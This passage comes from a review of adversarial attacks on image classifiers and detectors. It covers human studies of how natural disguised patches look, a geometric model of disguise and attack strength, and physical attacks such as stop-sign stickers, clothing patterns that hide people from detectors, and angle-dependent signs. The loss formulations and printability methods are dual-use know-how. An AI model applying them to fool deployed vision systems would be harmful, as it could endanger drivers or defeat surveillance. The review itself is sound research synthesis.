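Excluding people who failed the editing check doesn't seem to have affected the results much, although it could have left an unusually observant group. In the cAdv experiment, Fazlija and colleagues also tested seven people who had got only four of the six pairs right. Including them moved the average for altered images from −1.67 to −1.65.

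The test was lenient on the attacks because participants saw each image alone. Zhang, Zhang and Wischik had shown people the original and altered versions side by side, which makes small changes easier to find. But the victim classifier was adversarially trained, which made the test harder because the attacks probably had to make larger changes than they would need for an ordinary classifier.

### Attacks on the road

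People have more reason to question how a physical attack looks, since a strange pattern on a real car can attract attention. In *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reviewed 48 physical attacks and found that 20 of the papers emphasised how natural or stealthy their attack was. Eleven of those 20 reported no experiment to support the claim, and only five tested it on people, using very different methods.

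Li and colleagues then ran a common test with CARLA, a driving simulator. They made 2,688 images of vehicles in seven versions: one unaltered, one with harmless decorative paint and five with patterns from different attacks. They showed each version against two backgrounds, in two levels of light, from 32 combinations of angles and at three distances. The 126 participants, recruited on a university campus, looked at each image for 2.5 seconds while a device tracked their eyes, and then rated its naturalness on a five-point scale. Each image received ratings from at least ten people.

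The most natural-looking attack, MeshAdv, averaged 2.77, while unaltered vehicles averaged 3.93. AdvCam and DAS were presented as more natural-looking than earlier attacks, but both scored far below the unaltered vehicles. As in the previous study, even attacks that looked more natural than others did not look normal.

A naturalness rating is close to a judgement about alteration, but the two can differ. A real car with a cartoon painted on its door may look unnatural even though nobody doubts that the car and the painting are real. The experiment also used a simulator, in which even the unaltered vehicles scored well below 5.

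### Letting software judge the disguise

Human studies are expensive, so researchers often use software to estimate what people would think. Fazlija and colleagues tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024 that accepts images, by giving it instructions based on those for their human participants. Using GPT-4o to judge all the images from one fully successful attack would cost about $4.90, compared with about $293 for a human study.

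GPT-4o rated 95.8% of the real photographs as real, and it rated most of the altered images from four of the attacks as modified. But it rated only 29% of the images from AdvPP, the attack that people found hardest, as modified. It gave those images an average of +0.50, while people gave them −0.52. Its average ratings put the attacks in nearly the same order as the human gaps, with only DiffAttack out of place. GPT-4o is therefore useful for a first screening. An attack that it detects easily will probably be obvious to people too, but an image that it rates as real may still look altered to them. Newer models might do better.

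Image-quality metrics were much less reliable. Several compare a set of altered images with a set of real ones. The Fréchet distance, for example, summarises the features that a network extracts from each set and measures how far apart the summaries are. Fazlija and colleagues combined eight metrics into one ranking, which put NCF first and AdvPP and ACA last, although people found NCF the least convincing. Across the six attacks, the rank correlation between the combined score and the human gaps is about −0.75, where −1 would mean that the two rankings were exact opposites.

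Set size may explain part of this reversal. The Fréchet distance tends to be higher for small sets, and the attacks succeeded at very different rates, leaving about 2,700 images for NCF and 240 for AdvPP. The two attacks with the fewest images had the highest distances. A recoloured photograph also keeps its original shapes, so a network may extract similar features from it even when people find the colours absurd.

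Metrics that compare each altered image with its original avoid the problem of set size, but they also matched human ratings poorly. Fazlija and colleagues tested 15 of them. The best overall, TOPIQ, had a rank correlation with human ratings of 0.46 for SemanticAdv, but the correlation was usually below 0.3 and was −0.06 for cAdv. One reason may be that these metrics measure how much an image has changed, while the participants never saw the original. A large change can look more natural than a small one.

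Training a scorer on human judgements may work better. Li and colleagues trained a network on their participants' ratings and eye movements to predict how natural attacked vehicles look, and report that it did 64% better than the best method trained on other image-quality data. This doesn't show that the network would work on a crane patch, because a scorer trained on pictures of attacked vehicles should be good at judging more of them.

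### What helps a disguise

The vehicle study gives the clearest evidence that the choice of disguise matters. Three of its attacks, UPC, AdvCam and DAS, make their pattern look like a chosen picture, originally a bird, the cartoon character Pikachu and a smile. When Li and colleagues used a picture of a cat instead, the naturalness ratings rose by 8.1%, 6.0% and 5.0%. They suggested that people prefer pictures more closely related to vehicles, and an additional user study supported this. However, it isn't obvious why a cat would suit a car better than a bird would.

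The improvement was small. No attack averaged more than 2.77, so an 8.1% increase adds at most 0.22 points, while the gap between the best attack and an unaltered vehicle was 1.16. Changing the background had no significant effect, but the researchers tried only two, so a disguise may still need to fit its surroundings. They studied patterns on vehicles, not separate objects such as a minivan parked behind a dog.

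Viewing conditions mattered more, with the best ones raising ratings by up to 34.7%. Ratings were higher at a greater distance, in brighter light and from certain angles. The effect of distance fits with the idea that people miss details in small images, as they might with a small crane patch. But distance could also hide flaws in the simulator's pictures, so some of the increase may have nothing to do with the attacks.

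UPC looked more natural than AdvCam overall, but AdvCam looked more natural from some angles and at a distance of 10 metres. A researcher who tested only one view could therefore rank the two attacks wrongly.

Of these results, the eye-tracking data come closest to testing whether people notice a feature. Participants gave lower ratings when their gaze was more concentrated or stayed more on the vehicle. An odd pattern may have attracted their attention, or looking at the vehicle for longer may have helped them find something odd, but we can't tell which from the correlation. DAS was designed to avoid human attention, yet people's eye movements were no different for it than for the other attacks. People can also look at an object without noticing what is strange about it, and these participants already knew they had to judge how natural the picture was.

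Jiang and colleagues made their carriers less prominent by putting them in the background. They cite earlier research suggesting that an object's size, position, contrast and sharpness affect how important it seems, and that its meaning also attracts attention. Their human test supports the narrower claim that people can still choose the main subject when the carrier is in the background. They didn't vary the carrier's size or sharpness to see when people would start choosing it instead.

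There is less direct evidence that a disguise must look like a coherent object. In *Diffusion to Confusion*, people were much more likely to rate patches made by a diffusion model as natural than patches made by a GAN, but the patches differed in more than how recognisable their objects were. Even a recognisable object can look out of place.

The viewer's task probably has a large effect, since even unaltered photographs looked less real to people who were comparing them with more convincing fakes. Participants identified the main subject in the carrier study, judged naturalness in the vehicle study and judged whether images had been edited in the study of six attacks. Because each study also used different pictures, comparing their results can't isolate the effect of the task. Measuring it would require showing the same disguised images to several groups and warning only some of them.

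## Why do stronger attacks tend to lose their disguise?

To make a classifier more confident in a wrong answer, an attacker usually has to change the picture more. The change may then become too noticeable, because it is larger or has more contrast, or it may start to look like the target class. For example, if a patch is meant to look like a crane to people and a pufferfish to the classifier, strengthening it could make it too large to overlook, or could gradually make it look like a pufferfish to people too. How soon people see a pufferfish depends partly on whether they and the classifier recognise pufferfish by the same features.

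### A geometric illustration

The following model is invented for illustration and does not describe any real network. It treats each change to a picture as a vector whose length is the size of the change. The unit vector $w$ is the direction that raises the classifier's score for the target fastest, and the unit vector $v$ is the direction that makes the picture look more like the target to a viewer fastest. Their cosine, $c = w \cdot v$, is 0 if the classifier and the viewer use unrelated evidence and 1 if they use the same evidence.

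The shortest way to raise the classifier's score by $m$ is to move a distance $m$ along $w$, which also raises the viewer's impression by $cm$. To leave the viewer's impression unchanged, the attacker must remove the part of $w$ that points along $v$, which leaves $w - cv$. Moving by $a(w - cv)$ changes the viewer's impression by $a(c - c) = 0$ and the classifier's score by $a(1 - c^2)$, so $a$ must be $m/(1-c^2)$. Since $w - cv$ has length $\sqrt{1-c^2}$, the whole change has length

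$$\|\delta\| = \frac{m}{\sqrt{1-c^2}}.$$

The table gives the results for raising the classifier's score by 1.

| Cosine $c$ | Viewer's impression rises by (shortest change, length 1) | Length of a change that leaves the viewer's impression alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 1.005 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.15 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 2.29 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 7.09 |

Hiding the target barely lengthens the change at a cosine of 0.1, but at 0.99 the hidden change must be seven times as long as the shortest one. Disguising an attack is therefore still possible when a classifier responds to images much as people do, but it takes a much larger change.

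An attacker has to give up some of the disguise only when the size of the change is limited. If the change can be at most 1 unit long, the attacker can raise the classifier's score by at most $\sqrt{1-c^2}$ without affecting the viewer's impression. This limit is 0.995 when the cosine $c$ is 0.1, but only 0.14 when it is 0.99. To raise the score further, the attacker has to make the image look somewhat like the target to the viewer.

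Weak attacks may also stay disguised because viewers overlook a faint resemblance to the target. If viewers notice the target only when their impression of it has risen by 0.5, the shortest attack goes unnoticed up to a strength of 5 when the cosine is 0.1, but only up to 0.56 when the cosine is 0.9.

The model leaves out a good deal. In a real network, the best direction changes as the picture changes, so the cosine would differ between pictures and even during a single attack. The length of an arrow is also a poor measure of how visible a change is, as the weak match between image metrics and human ratings showed. The model also doesn't account for the need to make a disguise look like some other object while keeping the original subject recognisable. Researchers can still test its prediction that attacks on classifiers that use more human-like evidence should more often change what people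 see.

### Attacks that change what people see

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) checked what people saw after attacks on a very robust network. They used CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes such as horse, ship and truck. They trained the network adversarially on 500 million pictures, most of them synthetic. They then attacked the 10,000 test pictures with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, which could change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The network labelled 73.71% of the attacked pictures correctly, a record at the time, compared with 93.68% of the originals.

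That left 2,629 attacked pictures that the network got wrong. Three members of the research team and OpenAI's GPT-4 classified each one, and the people also said whether their confidence was high or low. The researchers counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. The other 727 pictures were invalid. The researchers called 39% of these "deceptive", because the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. They called the rest "ambiguous", because nobody could clearly see an object in them.

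Deceptive pictures are surprising because the attack had to stay within a norm bound that people often assume preserves a picture's meaning. One picture of a horse changed little in pixel terms, but it no longer looked like a horse to people and came to resemble the class the network reported. The network's answer is hardly a mistake in such cases. Deceptive pictures made up about 11% of the apparent errors in this test, and invalid pictures of both kinds made up more than a quarter.

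The study was small, and its raters knew that the pictures had been attacked. Some of the pictures were also hard already, since the network would have got 632 of the 10,000 wrong without any attack. But people's accuracy was on average 25% lower on the attacked pictures than on their originals, so the attack clearly had an effect. People labelled about 64% of the attacked pictures correctly. Assuming they would have labelled all the other 7,371 correctly, their accuracy on the whole test would be 90.46%.

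This figure is close to a limit that Bartoldson and colleagues had estimated by training many networks of different sizes on different amounts of data, fitting a curve to the results and extending it. The curve levelled off at about 90% accuracy under attack, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. They suggest that invalid pictures explain the limit, because neither people nor networks can reliably give a picture a label that no longer fits. The agreement is encouraging, but the curve extends far beyond any network they trained, and the human figure depends on an assumption about 7,371 pictures the raters never saw.

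The raters saw only pictures made by attacking a robust network, so the study can't show that the robustness caused the changes in meaning. Earlier experiments, as Bartoldson and colleagues describe them, make that explanation more likely. Elsayed and colleagues (2018) found that attacks on ordinary networks could fool people who had little time to look, and Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) also found that attacks can mislead people. Gaziv and colleagues (2023) found that attacks fooled people more easily if researchers had first made the network robust. People sometimes couldn't work out the right class in those pictures even with extra time.

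These findings fit the geometric model if robust training increases the cosine. One possible reason, cited by Bartoldson and colleagues, is that people and networks partly rely on the same spatial frequencies, from broad shapes to fine detail. When Zhang, Zhang and Wischik sampled handwritten digits, only the adversarially trained classifier produced clear digits of the target class, which is also consistent with robust training increasing the cosine.

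### When the meaning changes and the classifier does not react

The opposite error, which researchers call excessive invariance, occurs when a change gives a picture a new meaning but the classifier keeps its old answer. For example, if a crane covers most of a bee photograph, people may start to call the picture a crane while the classifier still labels it a bee.

The two errors are symmetric in the geometric model. Moving along $v - cw$ changes the viewer's impression without changing the classifier's score, and the formula for the size of the change needed is the same as before. Both errors therefore require larger changes as the classifier's evidence becomes more like the viewer's. But a classifier can also become less sensitive to small changes in general, including the ones that matter to people. It would then resist faint noise better and be more prone to excessive invariance.

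Standard robustness tests can reward this error because they count an answer as correct whenever it matches the original label. To score 100% on the CIFAR-10 test, a network would have to give the deceptive pictures labels that most people had rejected. Adversarial training may encourage the same error, because it trains a network to keep the original label for every attacked picture. Preliminary results from Bartoldson and colleagues suggest that attacks during training also produce invalid pictures.

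Their human test couldn't detect excessive invariance, because the raters saw only the pictures the network misclassified. The attack may have changed what people see in some of the other 7,371 without changing the network's answer. There may be few such pictures, since AutoAttack searches for the network's errors, not for changes in what people see. To find more, researchers would have to search directly for changes that alter people's answers but not the network's.

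Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing from the test any picture that AutoAttack can make invalid. This raises their network's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimated human score from 90.46% to 96.46%. Removing these pictures makes the comparison with people fairer, but the network had missed every picture they removed, so its score could only go up. An attack on a different network would make different pictures invalid, so a fixed list of removals may not suit other networks.

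### Fooling several classifiers at once

Attack strength can also mean success against classifiers that the attacker has never seen. In the geometric model, suppose that every classifier's direction has a cosine of 0.5 with the viewer's, and that the classifiers otherwise have nothing in common. The shortest attack of strength 1 on one classifier then raises any other classifier's score by $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. An attack that avoids the viewer's evidence doesn't raise the other scores at all, because that evidence is all that the classifiers share.

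Real classifiers can also share the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues described, which people may be unable to see. An attack that uses these features can transfer to other classifiers without looking like its target. This leaves open how much better an attack transfers when people can see the resemblance.

The carrier experiments give some idea of why. Jiang and colleagues recorded how often five other networks ranked the target among their top five classes. Hybrid carriers were meant to include some of the target's features.

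| Carrier | Composite, then attack | Inpaint, then attack | Joint inpainting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-target | 7.23% | 3.00% | 5.10% |
| Hybrid | 15.17% | 3.07% | 5.30% |
| Target | 34.23% | 52.13% | 55.07% |

Without a carrier, the rate was 2.17%. For composites, transfer rose steadily as the carrier looked more like the target. For the other two procedures, hybrid carriers made almost no difference. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the image generator, which often failed to draw the requested features when it filled in a background around the subject. A hybrid carrier that shows no features of the target is in effect a non-target carrier, so these results also suggest that the visible features matter.

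A picture with a target carrier does contain the target. If an ambulance stands behind a dog, a network that ranks "dog" first and "ambulance" fifth is fairly accurate, but this counts as a successful attack in the experiment. Before any attack, the ResNet-50 already ranked the target among its top five classes for 150 of the 600 composites with target carriers. The five other networks did so for about 36% of the pictures with target carriers, averaged over all three procedures.

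The presence of the target doesn't explain all the transfer. When Jiang and colleagues left out pictures for which a network had ranked the target in its top five beforehand, the average rate for composites, across non-target and target carriers, fell from 20.73% to 16.71%. The attack therefore added something that affected other networks, though it may only have made an ambulance already in the picture look more like one.

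Whether the networks were wrong also depends on what the label should describe. People almost always chose the dog as the primary subject, so "ambulance" would be wrong as the only answer but right as an answer to what else is in the picture. The cosine therefore depends on which question viewers answer. A carrier can work because people who name the main subject give little weight to a vehicle in the background, while a classifier may combine evidence from the whole scene.

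Jiang and colleagues also offer a theorem about transfer. It imagines an ideal classifier whose probabilities reflect what a picture really shows. Let $\gamma$ be the ideal classifier's probability for the target minus its highest probability for any other class. Let $\kappa$ be an upper limit on how far real classifiers differ from the ideal one on average, as measured by KL divergence. If $\gamma$ is positive, the share of classifiers that rank the target first is at least

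$$1 - \frac{2\kappa}{\gamma^2},$$

or zero if this is negative. With an invented $\kappa$ of 0.02, a margin of 0.4 guarantees that 75% of classifiers rank the target first, while a margin of 0.2 guarantees nothing.

The theorem requires $\gamma$ to be positive, which means that the ideal classifier ranks the target first and the target is the best description of the picture. It therefore guarantees transfer only when the classifiers are right. It does not cover a picture whose best description is still "dog", which is the case an attacker cares about. The experiments are better evidence than the theorem that target-like carriers help attacks to transfer.

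A strong attack doesn't have to damage the subject, which survived strong guidance much better with a target carrier than without one. But the attack preserved the subject by putting the resemblance to the target in the background, where anyone who looked could have seen it.

### Success and visibility in six attacks

The six attacks that Fazlija and colleagues tested on people also differed greatly in how often they fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50. The table lists them from least to most successful.

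| Attack | Success against the classifier | Average human rating of altered images (−2 to +2) |
|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 |
| SemanticAdv | 14.2% | −1.06 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 |
| NCF | 92.2% | −1.69 |

The most successful of the six attacks had the worst rating, and the least successful had the best. The rank correlation between success and rating is about −0.83. However, Fazlija and colleagues conclude that an attack's success against a classifier doesn't correlate with how well it escapes human notice, and six attacks are too few to tell. If success and rating were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong in either direction would occur by chance about 6% of the time. Without AdvPP and NCF, the correlation among the other four attacks is only −0.40.

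Fazlija and colleagues also warn against comparing average ratings across attacks, because participants rated real photographs differently in each experiment. The correlation between an attack's success and the gap in ratings between real and altered images is 0.71, which is in the same direction but is even weaker evidence.

The way images were selected may explain part of the pattern. Participants rated only images that had fooled the classifier, and an attack that succeeds 8% of the time may succeed mainly on photographs that need little change. NCF's images came from nearly the whole collection, including photographs that were presumably harder to attack. A fairer comparison would use only photographs on which all six attacks succeeded.

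The same researchers tested whether images that fooled more networks looked more altered to people. Across four ordinary networks, the human ratings had almost no correlation with the number of networks an image fooled. So although carriers transferred better when they looked more like the target, images don't have to look more altered to transfer.

AdvPP's result also reflects the classifier it attacked. In the original tests by Zhang, Zhang and Wischik, the attack fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 with more than 80% of photographs, but in the tests by Fazlija and colleagues, it fooled the adversarially trained network with only 8.1%. The photographs were different, and Fazlija and colleagues used settings that had worked on ordinary networks, so better settings might have helped. Still, the geometric model predicts a large drop when an attack tries to preserve a picture's meaning and the classifier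 relies on more of the evidence that people use.

Strengthening one attack is a cleaner test than comparing different attacks. In the carrier experiments, the adapted NatADiff succeeded far more often under stronger guidance, but the subject's average similarity to its original fell from 0.94 to 0.75, even though these averages leave out pictures in which the software couldn't find the subject.

### Visible changes that leave the meaning alone

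The participants who rated the six attacks judged whether an image looked altered, so their answers don't show that stronger attacks looked more like the class the classifier reported. NCF can spread an unrealistic red over a photograph of a lizard, and people will notice the red but probably still see a lizard.

In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) show that a clearly visible change to an image need not stop people from recognizing what it depicts. They laid semi-transparent geometric patterns over photographs from ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. Six people classified 25 photographs at each of four levels, from no pattern to one that covered the picture substantially, with no time limit. Their average accuracy stayed above 93% at every level. Five networks chose among the same ten classes, and most of them often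 did much worse, even with the faintest pattern.

The exception was a ResNet-50 that the researchers had trained further on photographs with a similar pattern. This kind of training helped networks handle patterns of a different shape, but not patterns in different colours. The networks therefore seem to have learned to ignore particular patterns more than to see objects behind patterns in general, as people do.

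The patterns didn't depict any object and the attack had no target, so they weren't disguises. But they show that an obvious change can fool a network without making the picture look like anything else. In the deceptive CIFAR-10 pictures, by contrast, a small change in pixel values was enough to make people see the wrong class. A picture can therefore keep its meaning after a large change, and limiting the size of a change doesn't guarantee that it will.

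Larger networks may be less vulnerable to such attacks. Zimmerli and colleagues tested 36 networks on six kinds of alteration, including geometric patterns, colour changes and artistic renditions. On average, attack success fell by about 13 percentage points for every tenfold increase in a network's size and by about 3 points for every tenfold increase in training data. The second figure partly reflects network size, since the larger networks tended to have more data. Nobody had optimised these alterations against a particular network, so the trend may not hold for an attacker who can compute the network's gradient.

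### A generator that reports both realism and success

The clearest claim against a trade-off comes from Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*. They report patches that look realistic and almost always cause the chosen error. They start from an ordinary seed patch, which a generator alters to fool the victim. The loss has three parts:

$$L = L_{\text{adv}} + L_{\text{patch}} + L_{\text{perc}}.$$

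The first part of the loss is $-\log$ of the victim's confidence in the target. The second penalises differences in pixel values between the new patch and the seed, and the third penalises differences in the features that a separate network, VGG16, extracts from them. The program then places the patch where a heat map from a ResNet-50 shows the most evidence for the target.

Patches 64 pixels across, which cover about 8% of a picture, have reported success rates between 99.59% and 99.99% against six ImageNet classifiers. But patches of the same size placed at random succeeded between 8.73% and 87.91% of the time. An attacker can therefore strengthen an attack by choosing a better position for the patch, without making it larger or more like the target.

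Kazoom and colleagues call a patch realistic if at least eight of ten people judge that it blends naturally into the scene. They don't report how many patches passed or how the votes split, so it is hard to know how realistic the patches were. Blending in is also only one part of a disguise. These judgments don't show what people would call the patch, or whether they would still name the original subject if the patch covered an important part of it.

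It is also unclear whether the patches resemble their targets, because one of the reported measures, target-class success, has two definitions. In the main text, it is the share of patches that a separate classifier assigns to the target class when given the patch alone. In the appendix, it is the share of attacked pictures that the victim assigns to the target class. The reported values reach 99.98%, which under the appendix's definition would mean only that the attack nearly always works. If the main text's definition is the right one, nearly every patch would fail the disguise test that Casper and colleagues used, because a classifier recognizes it as the target.

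An experiment that removed parts of the loss raises the same doubt. With both similarity terms and no attack term, nothing in the loss favours the target class, yet target-class success was 29.08% with heat-map placement, possibly because the seed patches already looked like the target. Random choice among 1,000 classes would give about 0.1%. The attack term alone gave 71.55%, and all three terms together gave 99.98%. This improvement is unexpected because extra constraints normally make an attack harder, as Casper and colleagues found. Kazoom and colleagues suggest that the similarity terms stabilise training.

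Some of the figures are hard to reconcile. For the classifier ViT-B/16, patches at the centre of the picture succeed 79.89% of the time in the main results and 99.89% in what appears to be the same setting in the appendix. The researchers describe the attack as black-box, but its loss includes the victim classifier's confidence in the target, and they don't explain how the generator learns from that without the classifier's gradient. The study is a reason to doubt that realism and success always conflict, but other researchers would need to reproduce it with clear measures of both.

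Its results for patch size are easier to interpret. Against a ResNet, patches 8 pixels across made it give a wrong answer 19.32% of the time and the attacker's chosen answer 5.45% of the time. These rates rose to 80.21% and 67.54% at 16 pixels, and to 97.75% and 93.79% at 32 pixels. Both were 100% at 128 pixels, but a patch that size covers about a third of the picture. An attacker can therefore strengthen an attack by making the patch more visible, even if it looks no more like the target. Kazoom and colleagues don't give human ratings for each size, so we can't tell from their results at what size people stop accepting the patch as part of the scene.

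## Do disguises survive printing, cameras and deployed systems?

In a digital test, the classifier receives the exact pixel values the attacker computed. With a printed patch, the printer only approximates the colours, and the camera's image then varies with distance, angle and lighting. Each step can weaken the attack, the disguise or both.

### What printing and photography remove

Printers can't reproduce some colours and get others slightly wrong. A patch that is 100 pixels wide in a photograph taken from 5 metres is only 25 pixels wide from 20 metres. Photographing it from 60 degrees to the side also halves its apparent width. Dim light reduces the differences between colours. Two shades 40 levels apart in daylight may be 4 apart at a tenth of the brightness, and camera noise can hide a difference that small.

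Fine detail disappears first because each camera pixel records the average of the light that falls on it. For example, a row of four small squares might have grey values of 10, 200, 10 and 200. If each camera pixel covers two squares, both pixels record 105 and the pattern vanishes. A row with values of 10, 10, 200 and 200 becomes 10 and 200, which keeps the edge between dark and light. Blur from movement or poor focus removes fine detail in a similar way.

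If the crane patch fools a classifier through a fine pattern in the feathers, it will probably fail when someone prints it and photographs it from across a room. Broad areas of pufferfish-like colour are more likely to survive, and could remain visible after the details that make the patch look like a crane are lost. The patch might then still fool the classifier from a distance at which people see only a blotch. People may well ignore the blotch, but it isn't a disguise because it doesn't look like anything in particular.

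### Averaging over many conditions

Attackers compensate by optimising a pattern for many conditions at once, as Athalye and colleagues did with many views of their turtle. The invented numbers below are the classifier's confidence in the target class for two patterns, and the loss is $-\log$ of that confidence.

| Pattern | Close up | Far away | From the side | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
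| A | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 2.00 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.71 |

Pattern A works much better close up, but pattern B works better on average across views. Fine patterns help only in views that preserve them, so averaging over views tends to produce broader shapes and stronger colours, which people can also see.

Simulated conditions may leave out something that matters in reality. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, therefore combined artificial changes with real photographs of road signs, which they took from various distances and angles and in various light. They looked for the change $\delta$ that minimises

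$$\lambda\,\|M\cdot\delta\|_p + \mathrm{NPS} + \mathbb{E}_{x_i}\Big[J\big(f(x_i + T_i(M\cdot\delta)),\, y_t\big)\Big].$$

The mask $M$ confines the change to part of the sign, because an attacker on a street can't repaint the background. The first term keeps the change small. $T_i$ turns and scales the pattern to match the sign in photograph $x_i$, and $J$ is the classifier's loss for the target $y_t$. NPS is a "non-printability score". For each colour in the pattern, it multiplies together its distances from all the colours the printer can produce, then adds up the results. If the printer can produce a colour exactly, one of the distances is zero, so that colour adds nothing to the score.

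*Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* suggests that patterns resembling objects survive a camera better than random ones. That seems reasonable, since objects have broad shapes, but experiments give it only mixed support. In *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors*, Hu, Kung and colleagues (2021) optimised the latent of a GAN to make pictures that would hide people from a detector, a network that locates and labels objects in a scene. They scored the detector from 0 to 100, where 100 meant that it found people as well as it did without a patch. A patch optimised without transformations reduced the score to 8.67 in a plain frontal view, but only to 63.37 when they applied all their transformations in the test. Optimising under the same transformations lowered that score only to 60.44. A plain grey patch in a frontal view gave 64.74.

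Training with in-plane rotation helped the patch withstand it, but training with any one of the other five transformations made the patch slightly worse at withstanding that transformation. Hu and colleagues suspect that the GAN can't produce a picture that withstands everything. If so, using a generator to keep the disguise natural also limits how well the attack can adapt to a camera.

### Ten printed patches

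Casper and colleagues made 100 disguised patches and printed the ten that gave the classifier the highest average confidence in the target class in the digital test. They photographed each patch beside nine objects in turn, including a banana, a backpack and a toaster. Without a patch, the classifier labelled all nine objects correctly. In the 90 photographs with a patch, its confidence in the target class averaged 0.312, with a standard deviation of 0.318.

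The average fell by less than half from digital images to photographs, so the same ten patches must have averaged less than about 0.62 before printing. The printed patches still did far better than ordinary pictures of the target did in digital tests.

The standard deviation is as large as the average, so the patches were unreliable. The two figures would be almost the same if the confidence were 0.63 in half of the photographs and zero in the other half. The ten patches were the best out of 100, so a typical disguised patch would presumably do worse. The 90 photographs of ten patches and nine objects are also weaker evidence than 90 independent trials would be, because one good patch can succeed beside several objects.

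Casper and colleagues measured only the classifier's response. Their result shows that part of the attack survived printing, but not whether people would have recognised the disguise in the photographs.

### Stickers that look like graffiti

Researchers at first disagreed about whether physical attacks worked. According to *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), Kurakin and colleagues demonstrated the first one in 2016, and Lu and colleagues soon replied that such attacks don't easily survive realistic changes of view. Athalye's and Eykholt's groups then built attacks that survived such changes.

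Eykholt and colleagues shaped black and white stickers like graffiti, because they expected people to be used to graffiti on road signs and ignore it. The stickers were meant to make a classifier, which the researchers had trained on 17 common American signs, label a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit. They photographed the sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, up to 40 feet away. Abstract stickers succeeded in all 15 photographs, while stickers that spelled "LOVE" and "HATE" succeeded in ten.

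All five failures of the word stickers happened within 10 feet, so loss of detail at a distance can't explain them. Distance seems to have mattered more in a test where a sticker was supposed to make another classifier label a coffee mug as a cash machine. All four failures in that test came at two feet or more, towards the far end of the range.

The researchers also filmed the stop sign from a car moving at up to 20 mph. The abstract stickers made the classifier label it as the speed limit sign in 84.8% of the frames they sampled, but they had cropped each frame to the sign by hand. When they used partly random crops instead, the stickers' average success rate was 70%. A similar attack on a second classifier, trained mainly on German signs, succeeded in 80% of the stationary photographs but 60% with the random crops.

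A second reply, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), pointed out that a car has to find a sign before it can classify it. Eykholt and colleagues answered that they had studied classifiers, and that an improved version of their method could attack detectors too.

Casper and colleagues count the stickers as a disguised attack, which makes sense because graffiti doesn't look like a speed limit sign. But the evidence that the disguise fools people is weak. Eykholt and colleagues didn't ask drivers whether they ignore graffiti, though it is plausible that they do.

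### Pictures on clothing

Patterns that hide a person from a detector have to keep working despite folds in the clothes and changes in posture and view. In *Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors*, Huang, Gao and colleagues (2019) started with natural pictures and limited how much they changed the pixel values, so that the results would look like ordinary decoration on clothes. They tested the patterns on virtual people in 20 simulated scenes, then attached them to volunteers and photographed the volunteers in five real scenes. The table shows how often the detector Faster R-CNN correctly identified a standing person.

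| What the person wore | Simulated scenes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| No added pictures | 98% | 100% |
| Ordinary pictures | 96% | 98% |
| Three optimised patterns | 39% | 67% |
| Seven optimised patterns | 37% | 59% |
| Eight optimised patterns | 7% | 17% |

The simulation overstated how well the attack worked in the photographs, especially with three patterns. Ordinary pictures had almost no effect in either setting, so the optimised changes must have caused most of the attack's effect. When volunteers walked towards the camera, the detector identified them in about 23% of 3,693 video frames.

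Huang and colleagues conclude that darkness generally weakens the attack because the camera captures the patterns badly. In the simulation, one version of the detector identified people wearing three patterns 64% of the time in the darkest scenes and 18% in the brightest. But light made hardly any difference to a version built on a different network, which identified them 73% and 70% of the time. Long distances, wide angles and motion blur also weakened the attack.

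They describe the patterns as natural-looking, but in the vehicle study by Li and colleagues, people rated cars with patterns made by this method well below unaltered cars.

Hu and colleagues printed one of their GAN-made pictures on a T-shirt and filmed the wearer beside someone in an ordinary shirt, about two metres from the camera. The detector they had used to make the picture found the person in the ordinary shirt every time, but it found the wearer of the printed shirt only 24% to 38% of the time indoors and 43% to 44% outdoors. A detector that they had not used to make the picture might have found the wearer more often.

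Such an attack only has to hide a person, so the picture doesn't have to resemble a target class. Hu and colleagues mostly used pictures of dogs. The disguise is good enough if people see a dog on the shirt and the shirt looks like something a person might wear.

Unlike the sticker researchers, Hu and colleagues asked people about the pictures, in two surveys of 24 participants each. In the first survey, 67% and 75% of participants voted that two of their patches looked natural, compared with 8% and 50% for two older patches. In the second, 62.5% voted for one of their patches and everyone voted for a real photograph of a dog. In *Diffusion to Confusion*, Hu and colleagues' patches got only 14% positive votes. That study may have used different patches, but its participants also saw more convincing ones made with a diffusion model, which probably made the flaws in the GAN-made ones more obvious.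 Participants in Hu and colleagues' surveys judged the patches as pictures, not as part of clothing, so the surveys didn't test whether the shirt would look odd in a street.

Later researchers have tried other ways to disguise patches. *Natural Adversarial Patch Generation Method Based on Latent Diffusion Model* (2023) reports that its patches look more natural than those of similar methods and remain competitive in digital and physical tests. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) describes patches that imitate paintings, in an attempt to keep the attack strength that natural-looking GAN patches often lose.

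### Signs that change with the viewing angle

*DARTS* (Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2018) proposed a sign that shows one thing to the driver and another to the car's camera. It uses lenticular printing, like postcards whose picture changes when tilted. Narrow lenses on the surface show strips of one picture from one angle and strips of a second picture from another.

Neither picture needs an adversarial pattern, and the attacker needs no knowledge of the classifier. The classifier labels its input correctly, since a person standing where the camera is would give the same answer. Sitawarin and colleagues therefore place this attack outside the usual category of adversarial examples. Making the classifier more robust won't help, because there is no error to correct.

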